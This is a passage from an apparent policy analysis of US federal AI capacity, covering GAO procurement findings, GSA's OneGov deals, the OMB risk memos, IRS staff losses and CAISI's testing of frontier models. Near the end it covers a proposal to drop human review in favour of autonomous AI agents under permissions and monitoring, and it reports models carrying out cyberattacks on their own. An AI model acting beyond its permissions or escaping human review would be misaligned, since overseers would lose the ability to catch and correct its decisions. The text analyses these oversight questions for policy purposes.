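Officials at all five agencies told GAO that they had too little access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Their agreement is less striking because GAO started with problems that most of the agencies had raised, grouped them into six areas and then confirmed that all five agencies faced each one. All five therefore also reported problems with data rights, slow purchasing, unclear requirements, testing and prices.

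More technologists would help with several of these problems, especially requirements and testing, but would do little to speed up purchasing. VA leaders said an ordinary contract could take two years to award and that approval alone could take up to a year.

GAO did not compare purchases that had expert help with similar ones that lacked it. Maven comes closest to a success story. Its officials built teams of computer scientists, software engineers and testers, and its contracts improved. But the officials also had several rounds of contracts in which to learn from their mistakes, so the experts may not be the only reason for the improvement.

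18F's closure could not have caused the faults in these contracts, because agencies had signed all 44 before GSA abolished the team on March 1, 2025. Some of the problems arose while 18F was available to help and before the AI Talent Surge began. A team of 18F's size could not have met the whole government's need for expertise.

However, the dates do not rule out harm from the cuts. GAO worked on the audit from October 2024 to April 2026, so some officials may have been describing shortages that the 2025 departures had made worse. GAO does not date the individual interviews or mention 18F. Its findings support the view that agencies need more technical help when they buy AI, but finding out whether purchases have become worse since the closure would take a study of contracts signed after March 2025.

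### The alternative: buying through GSA

In spring 2025, Trump ordered agencies to consolidate purchasing at GSA and to prefer commercial products. That April, GSA launched OneGov, through which it negotiates with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. In August 2025 it announced deals with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for their AI models, at promotional prices as low as $0.47 per agency. Agencies had placed more than 120 orders by May 2026, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). Laura Stanton, then the acting head of GSA's purchasing service, argued that the government loses bargaining power when each agency buys separately.

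GSA also runs USAi, the platform that lets agencies use models from several companies. GSA staff repeatedly run leading models through a set of performance tests, partly to see whether a new version justifies its often much higher price. GSA also wrote contract terms that limit what vendors can do with users' conversations. Ryan Palmer, who leads AI architecture at GSA, described this as handling "most of the boring work" so that agencies could start using AI quickly (Bracken 2026, *What do agencies get now that USAi isn't free?*).

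USAi therefore depends on in-house technologists too, but it concentrates them in one agency. This makes sense for a general chatbot, since dozens of agencies would otherwise repeat the same negotiations, security approvals and model comparisons. But GSA's tests cannot show whether a model reads a benefits office's claim files correctly. The office still has to define the task, test the model on its own cases and watch for errors.

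Central buying also suits only some kinds of AI. Of the thirteen purchases GAO examined, only USAi and an Air Force system, NIPRGPT, were general-purpose chatbots. Products such as seizure detection software or airport face matching need specialized requirements. OMB recommends custom contracts when an agency's needs are specific and it must be closely involved in the work. FEMA's planning tool, bought through GSA's catalog of preapproved vendors, shows the danger of relying on a standard contract.

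GSA has since tried to fix weak contract terms. A standard AI clause became mandatory for new GSA contracts on October 19, 2026 (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It requires contractors to tell the government within seven days of a change that makes a model materially more biased, less safe or less accurate. It also lets the government run its own automated tests of language models and suspend their use at any time. VA officials had told GAO that standard language of this kind would help them hold vendors accountable for security.

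Outside experts mostly welcomed the clause. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called it a significant improvement on earlier drafts (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). But Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, did not know what GSA meant by "unsolicited ideological content", which the government may test for. Agencies will need staff who can judge whether a change reported by a vendor matters for their work.

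### The deals and the audit in late 2026

The promotional deals let agencies try AI cheaply, but they may have weakened the government's bargaining position later. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert at George Washington University, warned that staff would come to depend on the tools and that switching would disrupt their work. She urged agencies to secure good terms while prices were low and to "build the capacity to walk away". That capacity is partly technical, because someone has to know whether another product would do the job and how to move to it. However, a GSA official said in FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* (2026) that some agencies had used the deals to negotiate their own contracts.

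Two of the three companies have moved to charging for use. GSA announced a 27-month agreement with OpenAI, due to start on October 1, 2026, with a 50 percent discount and no minimum purchase. Anthropic followed in late October with a 40 percent discount on the same basis (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its $0.47 price and extended the offer to February 28, 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). USAi stopped being free in September, and agencies now pay a platform fee plus the cost of what they use.

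Paying by usage suits an agency whose staff rarely need AI, which is why, for USAi, GSA preferred it to licenses, but it makes budgets harder to plan. Wilkinson cites Forrester analyst Tracy Woo's warning that a few heavy users can account for much of the bill. An agency will need people who can tell which tasks need an expensive model.

GSA estimates that OneGov's AI deals have saved about $1.4 billion and given roughly 3.5 million federal employees access to AI tools. The savings come to about $400 per employee. But OpenAI counted just over one million users across federal, state and local governments, so many employees with access may not be using the tools. If GSA counted a discount for everyone with access, it overstated what agencies would otherwise have spent.

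Officials at all the agencies said they had been left to work out on their own how to buy AI. OMB had told GSA to build an online library where agencies could share contract language and other lessons, but the four agencies with purchases in the sample had no policy requiring staff to collect such material. GAO recommended that each adopt one, a more modest remedy than hiring experts or centralizing purchases. All four agreed, and Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026. In an undated status list, GAO marks all four recommendations as open, meaning it has not yet confirmed what the agencies have done.

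## Using and testing AI with fewer specialists: the tax service and the federal testing center

Once an agency has an AI system, it must keep checking it. In the memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10), OMB director Shalanda Young (2024) told agencies how to do this and ordered them to stop using AI that failed the requirements. Technical staff do much of this work, as they do when agencies buy AI.

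### What the rules require

Young set minimum practices for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. Rights-impacting AI was a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone's civil rights, opportunities or access to critical services. This would include a tool that helps decide who receives a benefit. Safety-impacting AI could significantly affect human life, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets, and would include software that controls a dam.

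Before using either kind, an agency had to assess the system's purpose, its risks and the quality of its data. It then had to test the system in realistic conditions and have someone who had not helped develop it review the results. If a vendor would not share its code or data, the agency could run test cases through the system and study the output. Once the system was running, the agency had to watch for declining performance, repeat the realistic test at least once a year, train the operators and decide which actions needed human oversight. It also had to describe the system publicly in plain language.

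For rights-impacting AI, agencies also had to check whether the system worked worse for some demographic groups, consult the people affected, and notify individuals when its use led to a decision against them. Where practicable, they had to offer human review and a way to opt out.

Agencies had until December 1, 2024 to comply or stop using the AI, though OMB could grant up to one more year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system, but only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risk or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations".

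The Trump administration kept most of this structure. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), the memo known as M-25-21, merged the two categories into one, "high-impact" AI, and gave agencies until April 3, 2026 to put seven practices in place: testing before use, an impact assessment, monitoring, training for operators, human oversight, appeals, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. Agencies must still stop using high-impact AI that does not meet these requirements.

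In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) found this continuity more striking than the changes. Sorelle Friedler contributed to the Biden memo and may have reason to stress its legacy, but the two texts support the finding. The main losses were the opt-out, the notices to individuals and the specific duty to check whether AI performs worse for some groups.

Both memos state the standard for waivers in the same words, although *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) also calls the new one more permissive. Vought loosened the rules in two other places. He exempted small, temporary pilot projects that a chief AI officer has certified, although agencies must still follow the practices where they can. He also made it easier to take a system out of the high-impact category. OMB lists uses that it presumes to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and identifying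 criminal suspects. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could decide, after a documented risk assessment, that a listed use did not meet the definition. Now another official can decide this and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

### What agencies had done by the deadline

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done to meet the April 3, 2026, deadline for managing AI risk (*AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*). Veterans Affairs, which had the largest job, filled in the compliance details for 90 high-impact systems already in use, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies, and withdrew four others from use. The Labor Department said it had paused or ended every AI use that did not meet the standards.

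Some of the other claims of compliance were weaker. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory showed that nobody had completed the independent review. The State Department gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact systems. The Energy Department reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools as not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The new classification may be correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for an official decision.

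The departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither posted updated inventories nor responded to FedScoop. Homeland Security uses some of the most contentious AI in government, including Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to photograph people and identify them by matching their faces against a database.

Agency size and expertise do not explain the April results well. Langevin argues that compliance depends on technical staff and that smaller agencies will struggle most. The Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises people on probation and parole in Washington, told FedScoop that funding and staffing were "pressures". But Homeland Security had not finished either, and Langevin had cited it weeks earlier as an agency with relatively strong AI governance. A partial government shutdown had limited the department's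 work for more than 50 days, though Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this was no excuse because officials had known the deadline was coming. NASA also had not finished, although it had only one system to review.

The inventories also say little about quality. An agency can report that it tested a system without showing that the test was any good.

### The Internal Revenue Service

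The clearest evidence of how losing AI staff affects an agency comes from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Its chief information officer said in early 2026 that it had lost about 40 percent of its IT staff in 2025, according to Government Executive's *IRS faces AI skills gaps after pushing tech talent out, watchdog finds*. In March, GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) described how this affected the agency's AI.

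The IRS had 126 AI projects and systems in June 2025, up from the 10 it reported in 2022, and 61 percent were still in development. Some answer taxpayers' questions, and others score tax returns for the likelihood of errors or fraud. An official then decides whether to open an audit.

The IRS's research and analytics unit, one of the agency's two main centers of AI work, lost 63 employees, about 10 percent of its staff, between January and May 2025. Most had designed, developed or overseen AI projects, though for some, AI was only part of the job. Some retired or resigned, while the IRS fired others who were on probation or put them on long-term leave. It later rehired some of the fired employees but moved many of them to other work to fill gaps.

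A second team, under the chief technology officer, lost half its staff and two contracts that had supplied extra workers. It paused or stopped supporting 10 of its 11 projects. The group that oversees the agency's use of AI lost more than three-quarters of its people, including contractors. That group helped project teams follow the federal rules and kept the inventory of AI systems up to date.

One official told GAO that the IRS might never deploy a model for choosing which returns to audit. The obstacle was a possible shortage of auditors, not of AI specialists, because a ranked list of suspicious returns is of little use if nobody can examine them. Fewer audits would also weaken other models over time, because the IRS trains them on past audit results and needs new results when a change in tax law alters how people behave. With too few new results, the models may get worse at finding unpaid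 tax and may lead the IRS to audit more people who owe nothing extra.

Some of the faults GAO found were older than the cuts. For example, the IRS began work in November 2022 on a system to spot employees who might misuse its data, but did not add it to the inventory until June 2025. The inventory also left out AI tools that the IRS had bought from contractors to help build criminal cases. More than a quarter of the entries did not explain how the project would benefit the agency. The loss of most of the oversight group made these records harder to fix.

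The IRS agreed with all eight of GAO's recommendations, including one to identify its skills gaps and plan how to close them. It had few ways to close them quickly. A hiring freeze prevented it from using its special authority to hire data scientists, and its short-term hiring plans focused on auditors and customer service. Officials said they would have to rely on training existing staff, which GAO expected to close only some of the gaps. In February 2026, the IRS brought back a panel of tax professionals, data scientists and lawyers to review high-impact AI.

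None of this depended much on 18F or the old USDS. The IRS lost its own employees, and OMB's rules make each agency responsible for checking its own systems. USDS's successor, DOGE, did add to the disruption. Between February and June 2025, DOGE and the Treasury Department repeatedly asked IRS officials to justify individual contracts. The officials struggled to answer some questions because the purchasing staff who best knew the technical details had left.

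### Whether AI can make up for lost staff

The administration hoped that AI would do some of the work of the people who left. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers in May 2025 that an "AI boom" would at least partly offset the cuts at the IRS, as FedScoop reported. That August, Treasury's chief information officer ordered the department's IT organizations to start using approved AI tools immediately.

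Some evidence supports this hope. Taxpayers held nearly 25 million sessions with the IRS's chatbots and voice bots in the 2025 filing season, up from just over 5 million the year before. The IRS is also developing AI to explain and rewrite old code, including the code for a central taxpayer database, which is written in a language about 60 years old. It expects to need fewer programmers who know such languages. Treasury's chief information officer told GAO that buying approved commercial products would cost less than building custom models and would reduce the need for AI developers.

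But a chatbot session doesn't necessarily solve a problem, and the time savings would have to be very large to make up for lost staff. If an agency loses 40 percent of its IT staff, each remaining worker must do about 67 percent more to keep up. A State Department official estimated in October 2026 that the department's chatbot saved people about two hours a week. In a 40-hour week, that would let each person do about 5 percent more, far short of the 67 percent needed, though coding tools may well save programmers much more time than a general chatbot saves diplomats.

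The IRS lost many of the people who build, buy and check AI just as it was told to use more of it. Commercial AI products would ease the shortage of builders but not of testers. IRS research officials accepted that using such products could be sensible as long as the agency had proper controls.

### The dispute over human review

Staff shortages have also led some officials to question whether a person should check AI's work at all. Rudolf Rojas, an IT program manager and security lead at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October 2026 that keeping a "human in the loop" had become "untenable" because of cuts to staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, to do the work and then report back.

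Rojas proposed giving each agent the fewest possible permissions. The agency would first analyze its networks, separate the sensitive parts and monitor the agents continuously. He also called for national rules on AI and said vendors would have to improve their products.

Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at Customs and Border Protection, defended human review at the same event. He warned that AI already threatened security measures that agencies had considered extremely strong. He compared giving AI control to giving a child a gun, where the adult is still responsible for what happens.

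Rojas's safeguards are better suited to preventing unauthorized actions than to catching wrong decisions. Tight permissions can stop an agent from deleting files or reaching another network, and monitoring can detect attempts to do so. Neither would reveal that an agent had wrongly rejected a farmer's loan application, because the agent would have used only permitted records. For such high-impact decisions, M-25-21 still requires suitable human oversight and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal to a person. Vought allows for cases where a person cannot step in, such as a safety system that has to act immediately.

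The proposal also mostly changes which skilled people an agency needs. The agency might need fewer staff to approve each action, but it would need security engineers to set the permissions and investigate alarms.

### CAISI and the testing of companies' models

Agencies' checks on their own systems do little to reveal what the most powerful new models could do if misused. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been mainly responsible for that work. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave it its present role, with more emphasis on national security and foreign AI. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed its priorities, including promoting the use of American AI at home and abroad, tracking competition with China and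 protecting American models from adversaries.

CAISI can test a company's private model only if the company agrees. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, says the tests need specialists because a model's performance depends partly on the tools and software around it, so testers have to try different setups to find out what it can do. They also read hundreds of pages of the model's written reasoning to learn whether it solved a problem properly or failed because the question was faulty.

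CAISI has little money for this. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was about $15 million, made up of $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a $10 million loan spread over two years. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so the whole budget would pay for at most 43, with nothing left for computing. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $26 million for a basic program and $84 million to do everything that Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommends. IFP is campaigning for a larger CAISI, but it compared its estimates with staffing at similar bodies, including Britain's AI Security Institute.

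These figures do not show whether CAISI lost testers in the 2025 cuts, but the administration later wanted it to grow. The White House asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI for fiscal 2027, an increase of 80 percent. CAISI also recruited directly, inviting AI experts to apply for federal jobs and guest research posts, so it did not rely on 18F or USDS for staff.

The government's lack of preparation became obvious in spring 2026, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 proved much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. According to IFP, the White House hurriedly formed a task force, and the agency that defends critical infrastructure against such attacks still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release.

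On June 2, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order directs agencies to protect government systems against AI-enabled threats and to work with companies on AI security, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). According to OODA Loop's *White House Issues Executive Order Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, it also sets up a voluntary arrangement for developers of the most advanced models to involve the government before release. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says that the review window is 30 days and that the order creates no new mandatory regulation. Trump had rejected an earlier, broader draft hours before he was due to sign it.

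CAISI's part in this arrangement is unclear. A June 26 letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) highlighted the order's instructions to the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, none of whom runs CAISI. The White House completed the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Whichever agency runs the tests, a 30-day window leaves no time to recruit testers after a model arrives.

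In June, a House committee approved a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to establish CAISI in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte proposed raising the center's funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet know how much it would need, FedScoop reported. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

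Budd had written because of reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. By November, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. An Associated Press story that month, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), described the center as "tiny", without a permanent leader and no longer publishing its research. PBS News carried the same story as *AP sources* (2026), which said the center's officials had also been asked to report informally to a White House office.

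Closer ties to the White House could help test results reach decision-makers. But if the results stay secret, Congress and outside researchers cannot use them to check companies' claims about their models, even if the center hires more testers. Some public work has continued through Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers. In October, the company released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry. It was the first test from the company's partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).
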